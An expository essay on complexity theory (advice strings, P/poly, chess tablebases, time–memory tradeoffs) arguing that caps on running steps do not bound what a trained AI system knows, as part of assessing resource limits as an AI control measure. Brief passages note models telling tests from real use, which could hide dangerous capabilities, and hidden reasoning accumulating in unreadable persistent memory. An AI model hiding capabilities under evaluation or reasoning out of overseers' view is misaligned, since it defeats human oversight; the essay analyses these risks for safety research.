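# Precomputation and Advice: Why a Limit on Running Steps Does Not Bound What a Trained System Knows

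## What a limit on running steps says and what it leaves out

Developers use an enormous amount of computation to build an artificial intelligence (AI) system, and the finished system uses far less to answer each question. A *running limit* caps the computation that a system may use from receiving a question to giving its answer. It does not cover *precomputation*, which is work that someone does before knowing the question, storing the results for later use. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, has exact tools for describing how much stored results help. Cryptographers use the same tools because an attacker can prepare for months before intercepting the first message.

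Proposals to make powerful AI safer by restricting its resources go back at least to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which calls such measures "stunting". In a 2014 summary of the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher gives slow hardware, reduced memory and restricted data as examples. He also reports Bostrom's worry that developers will either stunt a system until it is just another dumb piece of software or stunt it too little to hold it back. Of these examples, only slow hardware resembles a limit on running steps. Reduced memory and restricted data affect what a system already has when the question arrives, which a cap on running steps does not change.

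### A chess player with a table

A chess player who may take only a few steps per move, too few to look more than a move or two ahead, will play badly in most positions. But suppose the player can consult an endgame tablebase, which lists every legal position with a small number of pieces and its outcome under perfect play. In those positions, the player can look up the result of each legal move and choose the best one, and so never throws away a win or a draw. The search that found those outcomes ran years earlier, on other people's machines.

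A tablebase program works backwards. It starts from all the checkmates and marks the positions where one side can checkmate on the next move, then those where the other side cannot avoid reaching one of these, and so on, a half-move further from mate each time. Positions still unmarked at the end are draws. The complete table for seven pieces covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, about 0.35 bits per position, as revoof reported on the chess site Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* (2018). Bojun Guo generated the tables in five months on two large machines, one with 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of working memory.

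A newer table covers some eight-piece positions. According to Lichess' *Op1* (2026), it holds about 5.0 × 10¹⁴ positions in about 69 terabytes, each with at least one white pawn and one black pawn standing in each other's way. These are only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach. A store of results can therefore be very useful even if it covers a tiny part of the possible questions, provided it includes the ones people ask.

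Looking up a position takes little work. The Lichess server guesses which side is winning, and it needs one lookup if the guess is right or two if the guess is wrong or the position is a draw. In each lookup, the program converts the position into an index number, finds the right block of the file by binary search, reads that block and decompresses it as far as the entry it needs. Binary search halves the list of candidates at every comparison, so size hardly matters. Even a single sorted list of all 5.0 × 10¹⁴ positions would take only 49 comparisons to search.

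In the longest ending in the seven-piece table, as revoof describes it, Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before White makes a winning capture. A plain forward search that considered only two moves at each turn would have to examine 2¹⁰³⁴ lines of play, more than 10³¹¹. Looking up the next move in the table takes about as much computation here as in a mate in one, even though the plan is far longer.

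Precomputing chess endgames has limits. There are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ eight-piece positions, some 90 times the seven-piece count, and Lichess considers complete tables for them "not on the horizon". A TalkChess forum thread, *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, does describe software for making such tables, and puts the largest single compressed files at around 5 terabytes. A game of chess starts with 32 pieces, so for most of the game no table applies directly. Looking up a stored answer also takes time. *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data* (Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues, 2024) found that the seven-piece table's format was the most compact of those compared and the slowest to query.

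### Training, inference and weights

In a modern AI system, the nearest thing to the tablebase file is the *weights*. Most current systems are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units, and each weight is a number giving the strength of one connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set the weights. During *training*, the network processes examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The first and largest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Later stages refine the result with narrower data or with rewards for correct answers. *Inference* is the use of the finished model, as when someone types a question and the computer runs the network with the weights that training produced.

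During inference, a *reasoning system* writes out intermediate steps, its *chain of thought*, before answering. Each additional step takes more computation, and a running limit restricts how long the chain can get.

The usual unit for both phases is the *FLOP*, one floating-point arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. *Training compute* is all the computation that developers use to produce the weights before anyone uses them, and most legal compute thresholds count it. *Inference compute* is the computation used to run the finished model on a question. A common rule of thumb is that each token (a word or piece of a word) takes two FLOP per weight in inference and six in training. By that rule, training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while producing an answer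 of 5,000 tokens takes about 10¹⁵. A limit on running steps set at 10¹⁵ FLOP would not cover the training compute, which is six billion times larger.

Theorists care less about a single step count than about how the count grows with the length of the question. A program runs in *polynomial* time if its steps never exceed some fixed power of that length, such as n² or n³ for a question of n symbols. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, is much faster. At n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. The storage needed for a table of answers can also grow exponentially. A question consisting of 100 yes-or-no items has about 10³⁰ versions, and nobody can build a table with an entry for each. Tablebases for seven chess pieces can be built because the pieces allow only about 10¹⁴ arrangements.

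### The argument under test

The case for a running limit as a safety measure can be put as follows.

1. A dangerous plan takes many steps of reasoning.
2. The running limit forbids many steps.
3. So the system cannot produce the plan.

Something close to this argument has a formal version. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind study how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. They measure the longest sequence of operations, each depending on the one before, that can take place between two points a human can read. This is a measure of depth rather than total steps, since many operations can run in parallel. They point out that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve certain planning problems that ordinary programs solve in polynomial time. A network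 of limited depth should therefore struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

Premise 1 does not specify when the steps take place, whereas premise 2 covers only the steps after the question arrives. The conclusion follows only if premise 1 means that a dangerous plan takes many steps *after the question arrives*. That holds for a reasoner starting from nothing. For example, a chess program that has only the rules will miss a win hundreds of moves deep if it cannot search. But it can fail for a reasoner that starts with stored results. The seven-piece table took five months of heavy computation, so its perfect play did require many steps, but a limit per move would not count them because they were all done beforehand.

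Brown-Cohen and colleagues faced the same difficulty in their own definition. Any function of n input bits has a circuit of depth about n, because the circuit can be a giant table of the correct output for every input. Such a table would make every task look shallow. They exclude it by requiring the circuit's size to be at most polynomial in the number of weights, and they acknowledge that there may be other such cases they have not thought of. A limit on depth or running time likewise restricts nothing unless size is also limited.

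A system can also add to its store after training. Suppose it keeps a memory from one question to the next, in a form that people cannot read. With each question, it can fetch an item, work on it a little and write it back. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the model's layers, width and number of tokens then give no bound on hidden reasoning. The computation behind a stored item could keep growing even if each answer stays within the limit on running steps.

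A store can also help with questions it doesn't list. Chess engines consult tablebases during a search, while the position on the board still has too many pieces for the tables to cover, to decide which endings to aim for. How much this helps depends on how much the engine can search. In a TalkChess thread, *Tablebase suggestion*, a user posted the results of 50,000 fast games between the engine Stockfish with six-piece tables and the same engine without them. The difference was 1.26 Elo points, with a margin of error of 1.46, so there was no measurable effect. Stockfish had time to search and is very strong without tables. A system limited to a few steps per move can't search as much, and stored results matter most when that limit is tightest.

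The chess case shows that the inference from "many steps" to "not within the limit" is invalid without a further premise about what the system has stored. None of this establishes that a trained model contains dangerous plans. A tablebase is exhaustive and its makers checked it, while the weights of a language model are neither an orderly list nor a complete one. But the results of long reasoning can reach the weights by known routes. One is *distillation*, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", whose long chains of thought take place before the student receives any question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples.

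### Three claims about what T steps can do

Even with the timing settled, "the system cannot do this in T steps" is ambiguous. It can stand for any of three claims:

- **No program can do this in T steps.** This covers every possible program, including those that nobody has written and every setting of the weights that no training run has reached.
- **No program we could find can do this in T steps.** This covers only the programs that people, or their training runs, can reach with the resources they have.
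- **This model cannot do this in T steps.** This covers one set of weights.

Each claim implies the one below it but not the one above. They also require different kinds of evidence, which causes most of the confusion.

Showing that no program can do something requires a proof, and such proofs exist. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) considers a gatekeeper program D that must decide whether a submitted plan behaves safely for its first T steps. D can always decide by simulating the plan for T steps. The paper proves that no correct gatekeeper can be much faster on every plan, and that none runs in time polynomial in the length of the plan plus the number of digits of T. For any given D, the proof constructs a plan that first runs D on the plan's own code, without any visible action. If D permits the plan, the plan opens the safe it was supposed to leave shut; if D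 forbids it, the plan does nothing. D's verdict is therefore wrong whenever it arrives early enough for the plan to act within the T steps. Writing down T = 10¹² takes only about 40 binary digits, so a short question can require an enormous amount of work.

This proof still holds if D contains a stored table of answers. The troublesome plan has to include all of D, including the table, so it is too large to be one of the plans in the table. D can still answer quickly and correctly about every plan that is in the table. For any finite list of questions, there is a fast program that stores the answers. A claim about all programs therefore needs either an unlimited supply of questions or a limit on how much the program may store. Complexity theorists use advice strings to make the storage limit precise.

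*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves limits of this kind for transformers, the network design behind most current language models. These limits hold however the model was trained. One task is to multiply together a long list of elements from a certain algebraic group with 60 members. A transformer that writes down the running product can solve it at any length. If it has to answer without the content of its chain of thought, its accuracy on sufficiently long lists falls to 1 in 60, the same as guessing. At the numerical precision used in the main text, this ceiling depends on a widely believed but unproved conjecture about shallow circuits. The small transformers that He, Fan and colleagues trained without a chain of thought did well on short lists and failed only once the list became too long for the network's depth.

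Claims about what we could find are weaker and much more common. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a network's depth as the depth of the shallowest circuit of permitted size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is likely to be intractable in general, so they exhibit some circuit and measure its depth instead. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, their hand calculation gives a depth of at most 11,662 and their automatic tool gives at most 14,856. The true minimum could be far lower. These upper bounds show that a certain depth is enough, but a safety case built on a running limit needs a proof that fewer steps are not enough, and failing to find a faster program does not prove that.

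Claims of this sort also go out of date. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, a single bishop move held the draw, but according to Lichess, about thirty years passed before anyone could show this convincingly. The first software able to resolve the position, from 2012, had to generate its analysis from scratch. A program can now look up the answer in the 2026 table, because people did more computation and kept the results. Training is a search for programs, so what "we could find" depends on how much computation is available for training and how much it takes to find a program and run it.

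Testing can directly address only the claim about one model. On two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, He and colleagues erased the chains of thought of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and accuracy fell by 0.52 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. This large drop is good evidence that those models needed their running steps on those problems. But nobody knows the best accuracy a model could reach on these benchmarks without a chain of thought, so the experiment does not rule out a differently trained model that answers many of the same problems immediately.

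Tests of a single model can overstate its reasoning ability or understate what a model could do within the same limit on running steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that performance in pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk, and that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous capabilities. It also describes data contamination, a form of accidental precomputation in which a model has trained on the questions that evaluators later ask. An evaluator who sees such a model solve a hard problem in a few steps credits it with fast reasoning, when the answer was in its training data. If the answer was not in that data, the evaluator may record that the model cannot solve the problem within the limit, but the next training run can make that finding false without any change to the limit.

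## Advice strings and circuit families

The chess player with a tablebase consists of a short lookup program and an enormous file. Complexity theorists study such combinations by letting the file contain anything, as long as its contents are fixed before the question arrives. They count the file's length and ignore the work of producing it.

### Circuits and advice

*Circuits*, a draft textbook chapter by Arora and Barak (2006), defines a *Boolean circuit* as a diagram with no loops for computing an output from bits. Its input nodes carry the bits of the question, and every other node is a *gate*. An AND gate gives 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate gives 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. The *size* of the circuit is the number of nodes. For example, the circuit (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y) outputs 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1. It has two input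 nodes and four gates, so its size is six. Evaluating a circuit means working out each gate once, so size also measures running time.

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem with questions of every length needs a *circuit family*, a sequence C₁, C₂, C₃, … with one circuit for each length. The family decides a yes-or-no problem if each Cₙ outputs 1 on exactly those n-bit questions whose answer is yes. C₁₀₁ need not resemble C₁₀₀, and there may be no procedure that produces every circuit in the family. Theorists call such a model *nonuniform*. An ordinary program is *uniform*, because the same finite text handles questions of every length.

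A machine with *advice of length f(n)* is an ordinary program that receives an *advice string* of f(n) bits along with each n-bit question. The string can differ for each length n, but it must be the same for all 2ⁿ questions of that length. Lipton and Karp (1982) named the model in *Turing machines that take advice*. In a passage that Arora and Barak quote, they discuss the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. They consider the possibility that no polynomial-time program solves it for all formulas, but that for each length ℓ a very short program handles every formula of that length in ℓ² steps.

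### Two definitions of P/poly

The class *P/poly* contains the yes-or-no problems that circuit families of polynomial size can decide, meaning that some fixed power of n bounds the size of Cₙ. Equivalently, it contains the problems that polynomial-time machines can decide with advice of polynomial length.

To convert a polynomial-size circuit family that decides the problem into advice, let the advice for length n be a description of Cₙ that lists each gate's type and the nodes that feed it. A circuit with s nodes takes roughly 2s log₂ s bits to describe, so the length of the advice is also polynomial in n. The machine reads the description, sets the circuit's inputs to the bits of the question and evaluates the gates in order. The same program works for every n, with a different description for each.

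*From advice to circuits.* Suppose instead that a machine decides the problem in polynomial time with polynomial advice. Arora and Barak first rewrite the machine so that the positions of its reading heads at each step depend only on the step number and the length of the input. This at most squares the running time, up to a constant factor. They then describe each step by a snapshot of the machine's internal state and the symbols under its heads. Each snapshot depends only on the one before it and on what each head last left in the cell it is now reading, so a constant-size circuit can compute it from earlier snapshots. Joining these circuits, one per step, gives a polynomial-size circuit whose inputs are the question and the advice. Finally, they *hardwire* the advice by replacing the advice inputs with constants, which leaves a circuit that takes only the question.

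The proof shows that stored data and program structure are interchangeable. It makes no difference to the theory whether precomputed results are in a file the program reads or in the program's own wiring, so a cap on storage has to count both.

P/poly is more powerful than ordinary polynomial time only because it sets no limit on how hard the circuits are to produce. Arora and Barak show that if a program with very little working memory must be able to generate Cₙ from n, polynomial-size families decide exactly the problems that ordinary polynomial-time programs decide. Cryptographers often require their systems to withstand every attacker in P/poly, because this covers attackers who have done heavy computation in advance.

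In this model, the time limit depends only on the length of the question, not on the length of the advice, as the University of Waterloo's *Non-Uniform Computation* explains. A polynomial-time machine therefore cannot read more than a polynomial amount of advice, however long the advice is.

### What a few bits can stand for

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. If we number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can write the question of whether program n halts in *unary*, as a row of n ones. Each length then has only one question, so one bit of advice per length is enough: 1 if program n halts and 0 if it does not. The machine checks that the question consists of ones and outputs the bit, which takes about n steps. A polynomial-time machine with one bit of advice per input length can thus solve a problem that no program can solve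 without advice, however long it runs. Arora and Barak use a close variant of this example.

This does not contradict Turing's theorem, which rules out a program that produces the whole sequence of bits. By definition, advice only has to exist, and the right bit for program n exists because the program either halts or it doesn't.

Unary notation makes this example look easier than it is, because a question about program one million is a million symbols long. If the question is instead the program's own text, there are up to 2ⁿ programs of length n, and a table with one bit for each would be exponentially long. But the answers can be compressed into a count of the programs of up to n bits that halt. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of up to n bits, so the count fits in n + 1 bits. A machine given this count as advice can run all the programs in parallel until that many have halted, and the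 rest will never halt.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin found a single number whose first n bits determine, for every n, which programs of up to n bits halt. It is defined for a programming language in which no valid program is the beginning of another. If a program is chosen by flipping a coin for each bit, Chaitin's *halting probability*, Ω, is the probability that the program halts. Each halting program of length k contributes 2⁻ᵏ to Ω.

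1. Cut Ω off after n binary digits and call the result Ωₙ. The true value is higher than Ωₙ, but by less than 2⁻ⁿ.
2. Run all programs of all lengths in parallel, starting new ones as time goes on. Whenever a program of length k halts, add 2⁻ᵏ to a running total. The total eventually reaches Ωₙ.
3. Suppose that a program of at most n bits is still running at that point and halts later. It would add at least 2⁻ⁿ and push the total above Ω, which is impossible. So it never halts.

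Some famous open problems are halting questions. For example, a program could check even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It would halt only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The program is short, so a few thousand bits of Ω would be more than enough to settle the conjecture.

Using those bits would take a very long time, however, because the wait in step 2 grows faster than any function that a program can compute. If it did not, a program could compute a safe waiting time and decide the halting problem without advice. The length of advice does not determine how long it takes to use. A machine under a tight running limit could use the single bit in the unary example at once, but it could do nothing with Ω.

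Neither the limit on running steps nor the limit on advice length bounds the computation needed to produce the advice. The same is true of finite problems. The answer to whether White, Black or neither side can force a win from the opening position in chess fits in two bits, but nobody has come close to doing the computation needed to find it. The size of a trained model is also a poor guide to how much computation went into training it. By the rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token, training on twice as much text doubles the training compute but doesn't change the size of the weight file.

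### Fixing the coin flips

Adleman's theorem describes advice that people do use, unlike advice on the halting problem, which no one could obtain. Leonard Adleman first proved the theorem in a weaker form in 1978. It concerns *randomized algorithms*, programs that flip coins as they run and sometimes make mistakes. The class *BPP* contains the problems that such programs can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3 on every question. According to the theorem, every problem in BPP is also in P/poly. For each question length, one fixed list of coin flips gives the right answer to every question of that length. Trevisan (2010) proves the theorem in three steps in lecture notes for a Stanford course.

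To shrink the error, we run the algorithm k times with new coin flips and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if the number of correct runs falls well below its average. By the Chernoff bound, a standard estimate, the probability of this is at most e^(−k/18), which is no more than 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ when k is at least 18(n + 1) ln 2, or about 12.5(n + 1). For questions of 100 bits, that means 1,261 runs.

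Let r be a random string of the coin flips for all k runs. The probability that r gives a wrong answer to a given question is at most 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities (the *union bound*). There are 2ⁿ questions, so the probability that r fails on at least one of them is at most 2ⁿ × 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = 1/2.

At least half of all possible strings therefore give the correct answer to every question. Hardwiring one of them produces a circuit that flips no coins, never makes a mistake and is still of polynomial size.

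Trevisan stresses that this proves only that a good string exists, since nobody knows how to find one efficiently. Good strings are nonetheless common. With enough extra runs to reduce the error probability on each question to 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺⁵⁰⁾, a random string has at most one chance in 2⁵⁰ of failing on at least one of the 2ⁿ questions. Coin flips therefore produce advice that is almost certainly correct, but the obvious way to make sure is to try the string on every question. Theorists generally conjecture that BPP equals ordinary polynomial time, in which case deterministic programs could solve the same problems efficiently without the advice.

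One example is the Miller–Rabin test, which checks whether an odd number N is prime. The test first writes N − 1 as 2ˢ × d, where d is odd. It then chooses a number a, called the *base*, and computes the remainder of aᵈ on division by N. It squares this remainder up to s − 1 times, taking the remainder on division by N each time. N passes if the first value is 1 or any of the values is N − 1. A prime passes for every base, so a number that fails is certainly composite. An odd composite number passes for at most a quarter of the possible bases.

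A random base can therefore give the wrong answer. For example, N = 2047 is composite (23 × 89), but it passes as a prime with base 2 because N − 1 = 2 × 1023 and 2¹⁰²³ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. Base 7 correctly shows that it is composite.

There are fewer than 2³¹ odd composite numbers of up to 32 bits, and each passes the test on 16 random bases with probability at most 4⁻¹⁶, or 2⁻³². By the union bound, a random list of 16 bases has about an even chance or better of giving the correct answer for all of them. Just three bases, 2, 7 and 61, are enough for every odd number below 4,759,123,141, which covers all odd 32-bit numbers, provided the tester skips any base equal to the number being tested. The first twelve primes are enough for all 64-bit numbers.

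The numbers 2, 7 and 61 take up eleven bits in binary. Using them as bases turns a randomized primality test into an exact one for more than four billion numbers, and each test takes around a hundred squarings and some multiplications. The bits themselves don't show that they work. Establishing that took mathematical argument and a computer search, which the user of the test doesn't have to repeat. Advice isn't strictly necessary here, because a polynomial-time method for testing primes without randomness has existed since 2002, but the fixed bases are much faster in practice.

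### The giant lookup table

Advice can range from a single bit to a list of the answers to every question. Any yes-or-no problem, even an undecidable one, has circuits of size about n × 2ⁿ, since the circuit for length n can contain a table of all 2ⁿ answers. If storage is unlimited, a short running time does not rule out any problem.

Philosophers know this table from an argument about intelligence in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block imagined a machine that passes an hour-long test by pure lookup. Programmers first list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one and types its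 next line.

Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that what looks like intelligence belongs to its programmers. He compares it with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies. The person at the other end of a radio hears each question before answering it, whereas Block's programmers put everything they contribute into the machine before the conversation starts. This makes the machine a pure case of precomputation. A limit on the steps it takes per reply would not stop it from giving replies that took its programmers long thought to produce.

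In a simpler case, where each prompt is 50 words long and each word comes from a vocabulary of 100,000, such a table needs an entry for each of (10⁵)⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰ possible prompts. The complete seven-piece chess table has about 4 × 10¹⁴ entries. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, gives the volume of the observable universe as about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths. A Planck length is far smaller than any particle, yet each cubic Planck length would have to hold about 5 × 10⁶⁴ entries.

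A table for a whole conversation is much larger. McDermott allows the judge a vocabulary of 10,000 common words plus a few invented ones and some punctuation, and estimates 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs per turn. For 50 turns, he raises 10³⁶⁷ to the 50th power, which gives 10¹⁸³⁵⁰. (He prints 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, but the error doesn't affect his argument.) Tricks such as storing the judge's name once, instead of having a separate branch for every name, barely reduce these numbers.

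Binary search would still find one entry among 10²⁵⁰ in 831 comparisons, but calling this fast assumes that reading any entry takes a single step, however far away it is. Even if the table held one entry per cubic Planck length, light would need more than 10³² years to cross it. The lookup therefore seems fast partly because of how theorists count steps.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) argues that anyone who claims no computer could pass the Turing test must appeal to limits on resources. If the two parties can exchange at most 10²⁰ bits, which is a generous limit, the number of possible conversations is finite. A table of correct replies therefore exists in the mathematical sense, and a program that consults it would pass. A claim about resources might be that every program able to pass needs time, memory or program length that grows exponentially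 with the length of the conversation. Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence for this claim and adds that, even if it were true, there would be little hope of proving it with current mathematics. He also mentions the mathematician Gil Kalai's suggestion that an efficient program might exist but take exponential resources to find.

A claim that no system can do something in T steps likewise needs a limit on storage, and then someone has to prove it.

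Filling the table is harder than searching it. At only one operation per entry, it would take 10²⁵⁰ operations, compared with about 6 × 10²⁴ for the training run worked out earlier. McDermott considers two ways to do it. Actors could play out every conversation in advance, which would make the table a recording of their thoughts. Or a computer could start from a working model of a human mind and mechanically convert it into a table. He argues that we could not dismiss this second table as unintelligent, because it would be an optimized version of the original program. Block would disagree, since he thinks intelligence depends on how a system produces its replies. This dispute does not affect the point about running limits, because in both cases someone or something did the computation before the judge typed a word.

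No real system contains the giant table. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10¹² bits, far too few to hold a separate reply to each of 10²⁵⁰ prompts. If it gives sensible replies to most of them, it must build those replies from parts that many prompts share. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) gives the example of a girl who has memorized her single-digit multiplication table. With those 100 products and the method taught in school, she can multiply numbers of any length. If she also memorized every product of two- and three-digit numbers, she would need 980,100 more entries, but she could answer those problems at once and would need fewer steps for longer ones. Real systems also combine stored results with computation, and the useful question is how much of one can replace the other.

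### A deployed model is a single circuit

A circuit family has infinitely many members, and a deployed model corresponds to just one. The model's weights don't change, its input has a maximum length, and its arithmetic has fixed precision. If it also keeps no memory between questions and its answers have a maximum length, it computes a function from one finite set to another, which a single circuit can also compute. If the model picks its words partly at random, the random bits count as extra inputs. By the estimate given earlier, a 5,000-token answer from a model with 100 billion weights takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP. A circuit for one floating-point operation needs on the order of a thousand gates, so the whole circuit would have about 10¹⁸ gates.

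The distinction between polynomial and exponential growth means little for a single circuit, because its size and the length of its input are fixed. Undecidability doesn't rule out such a circuit either. No program solves the halting problem for all programs, but some circuit answers correctly for every program of up to 1,000 bits. That circuit could be a table of about 2¹⁰⁰¹ bits, or something far smaller that nobody knows how to find.

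Claims about growth are therefore weaker than they sound when applied to a particular model. A problem is outside P/poly if, for every polynomial, the smallest circuits that solve it exceed that polynomial in size at infinitely many input lengths. Those lengths could all be longer than any question people will ever ask. Arora and Barak raise this possibility for a version of satisfiability. They imagine a small circuit that solves every instance with up to 100,000 variables, and a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to discover it and put it on a chip. The chip would threaten every encryption scheme that doesn't use a huge key, and it could exist even if satisfiability is outside P/poly.

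Conversely, membership in P/poly does not guarantee that a problem's circuits are small enough to be practical. A family of size n¹⁰⁰ counts as polynomial, although its circuit at n = 10 has 10¹⁰⁰ nodes. Aaronson compares an exponential program that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps with a polynomial one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. At n = 1,000,000, the exponential program takes about one step and the polynomial one takes 10⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰. He defends the distinction because polynomial-time methods have often been fast in practice, and exponential ones slow. That is a reasonable rule of thumb for algorithms that people design, but it is much less reassuring in a safety case, where a single unusual circuit at the relevant length would be enough to break the guarantee.

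The small transformers that He and colleagues trained show the same gap. They did well on short lists despite the proven limit on long ones. To rely on such a result, a developer needs to know the input length at which the limit takes effect, and a statement about growth alone doesn't give that length. Some theorems do give explicit circuit sizes for specific input lengths, mostly by counting how many different functions small circuits can compute.

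Growth rates still tell us something about successive models. Developers keep lengthening input windows, and each new model gets its own weights, much as each input length in a circuit family gets its own circuit. If a problem needs exponentially large circuits at all large enough lengths, then beyond some point each fixed increase in the question's length multiplies the required circuit size. Ever larger training runs could not keep up with that for long. But this forecast is about a sequence of systems, and it doesn't settle whether the answer is already in the weights of the model in use today.

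## What stored memory buys in running time

No real system can store the answer to every question, but a much smaller store can still save a lot of running time. Cryptographers have worked out how much time this saves for a problem called *function inversion*. The problem uses a function f that maps each number from 1 to N to a number in the same range. Computing f(x) from x is easy. The task is to find an input x for which f(x) = y, given an output y.

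Breaking a cipher can mean inverting a function. Suppose a spy has the encrypted version of a standard message but not the key. If f(x) is the encryption of that message under key x, inverting f on the encrypted version reveals the key.

An algorithm for function inversion works in two phases. In the *preprocessing phase*, it can examine f without a time limit, and it writes an advice string of S bits. In the *online phase*, it receives y and has T steps to evaluate f or look things up in the advice, and a running limit caps only these T steps. The advice can depend on f but not on y.

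With no advice, the online phase has to try one input after another, which can take N steps. At the other extreme, the advice can be a complete reverse table of f, similar to a chess tablebase. *The Function-Inversion Problem* calls this the trivial solution. The table stores about N entries, and inverting f takes one lookup. A *time–memory tradeoff* is a rule for what is possible between these two extremes. The rules below ignore factors that grow no faster than a power of log N, so S can stand for either the number of stored entries or the number of bits.

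### Walking around a cycle

The easiest case is a *permutation*, a function that never gives the same output for two different inputs. If we start at any number and keep applying f, we eventually return to it, so the numbers form one or more cycles. The cryptographer Martin Hellman published a method for this case in 1980, and Nayebi, Aaronson and colleagues (2014) explain it in *Quantum lower bound for inverting a permutation with advice*.

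As a small example, let f(x) be the remainder of 3x on division by 17. This function arranges the numbers from 1 to 16 in a single cycle:

1 → 3 → 9 → 10 → 13 → 5 → 15 → 11 → 16 → 14 → 8 → 7 → 4 → 12 → 2 → 6 → 1

In the preprocessing phase, we walk around the cycle and store every fourth number (1, 13, 16 and 4), each with the stored number before it. Suppose the target is 11. We want the number just before it, but we can only walk forwards using f.

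1. Walk forwards from 11 to a stored number. Here, one step is enough, because f(11) = 16.
2. Jump back to the previous stored number, 13.
3. Walk forwards from 13 to the target: 13 → 5 → 15 → 11. The number just before 11 is 15, so f(15) = 11.

The two walks take four evaluations of f in total, and this is true for every target. (There are easier ways to invert this particular function, but the method also works when there are none.)

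Storing S equally spaced numbers leaves gaps of length N/S, so an inversion takes T steps, where T is about N/S, and S × T is about N. For N = 10¹², a million stored numbers reduce the search from as many as 10¹² steps to about a million. If the permutation has several cycles, the short ones need no stored numbers, because walking forwards from the target soon reaches the number before it. Andrew Yao proved in 1990 that no method can do substantially better for permutations.

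### Chains that merge

Most functions that attackers want to invert behave more like *random functions*, whose outputs are each set by chance, than like permutations. Several inputs can therefore share an output. Once two walks reach the same number, they stay together, and the later steps don't show how each walk got there.

In *Improved Time-Space Tradeoffs for 3SUM-Indexing*, Dinur and Golovnev (2025) explain Hellman's method for inverting a random function f. The preprocessing phase picks many random starting numbers. It applies f repeatedly to each one, t times, and stores only the first and last numbers of the resulting *chain*. To invert y, the online phase applies f repeatedly, starting from y, up to t times, and checks after each step whether it has reached the end of a stored chain. If it has, it goes back to the start of that chain and applies f until it reaches y. The number just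 before y is an answer. Sometimes y isn't on the chain, because the walk from y joined the chain only at a later point, and the search has to continue.

Merging limits how many numbers one table of chains can cover. Suppose the table has m chains of t steps each, which pass through about mt different numbers. Each step of a new chain then has a chance of about mt/N of landing on one of these numbers, so the chance of a merge over t steps is about mt²/N. Once mt² reaches N, most new chains merge with old ones and add few new numbers. The table then covers about N/t numbers, or only one in every t.

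Hellman therefore used about t tables, each with its own variant of f. Each variant applies f and then scrambles the result in a simple, reversible way. Chains in different tables can pass through the same number without merging, because their next steps differ. Inverting any variant also inverts f, since the scrambling is easy to undo.

There are now t tables of m chains, so S is about mt. The online phase takes about t steps for each of the t tables, so T is about t². Since mt² = N, it follows that S²T = (mt)² × t² = (mt²)² = N².

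For N = 10¹², the method could use 10,000 tables, each with 10,000 chains of 10,000 steps. It would then store 10⁸ chains and take about 10⁸ steps per inversion, both a hundred times more than for a permutation. A limit of 10⁹ running steps would stop a search without advice in almost every case, but not this method.

Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, apply the method to AES, a standard cipher, with 128-bit keys. Their function encrypts the number 0 under the key, then flips a few bits in a pattern that differs for each table. With about 2⁸⁵ stored chains, finding a key takes about 2⁸⁵ steps, compared with 2¹²⁸ steps to try every key. However, building the tables takes about 2¹²⁸ encryptions, and storing them would take more than 10²⁶ bytes.

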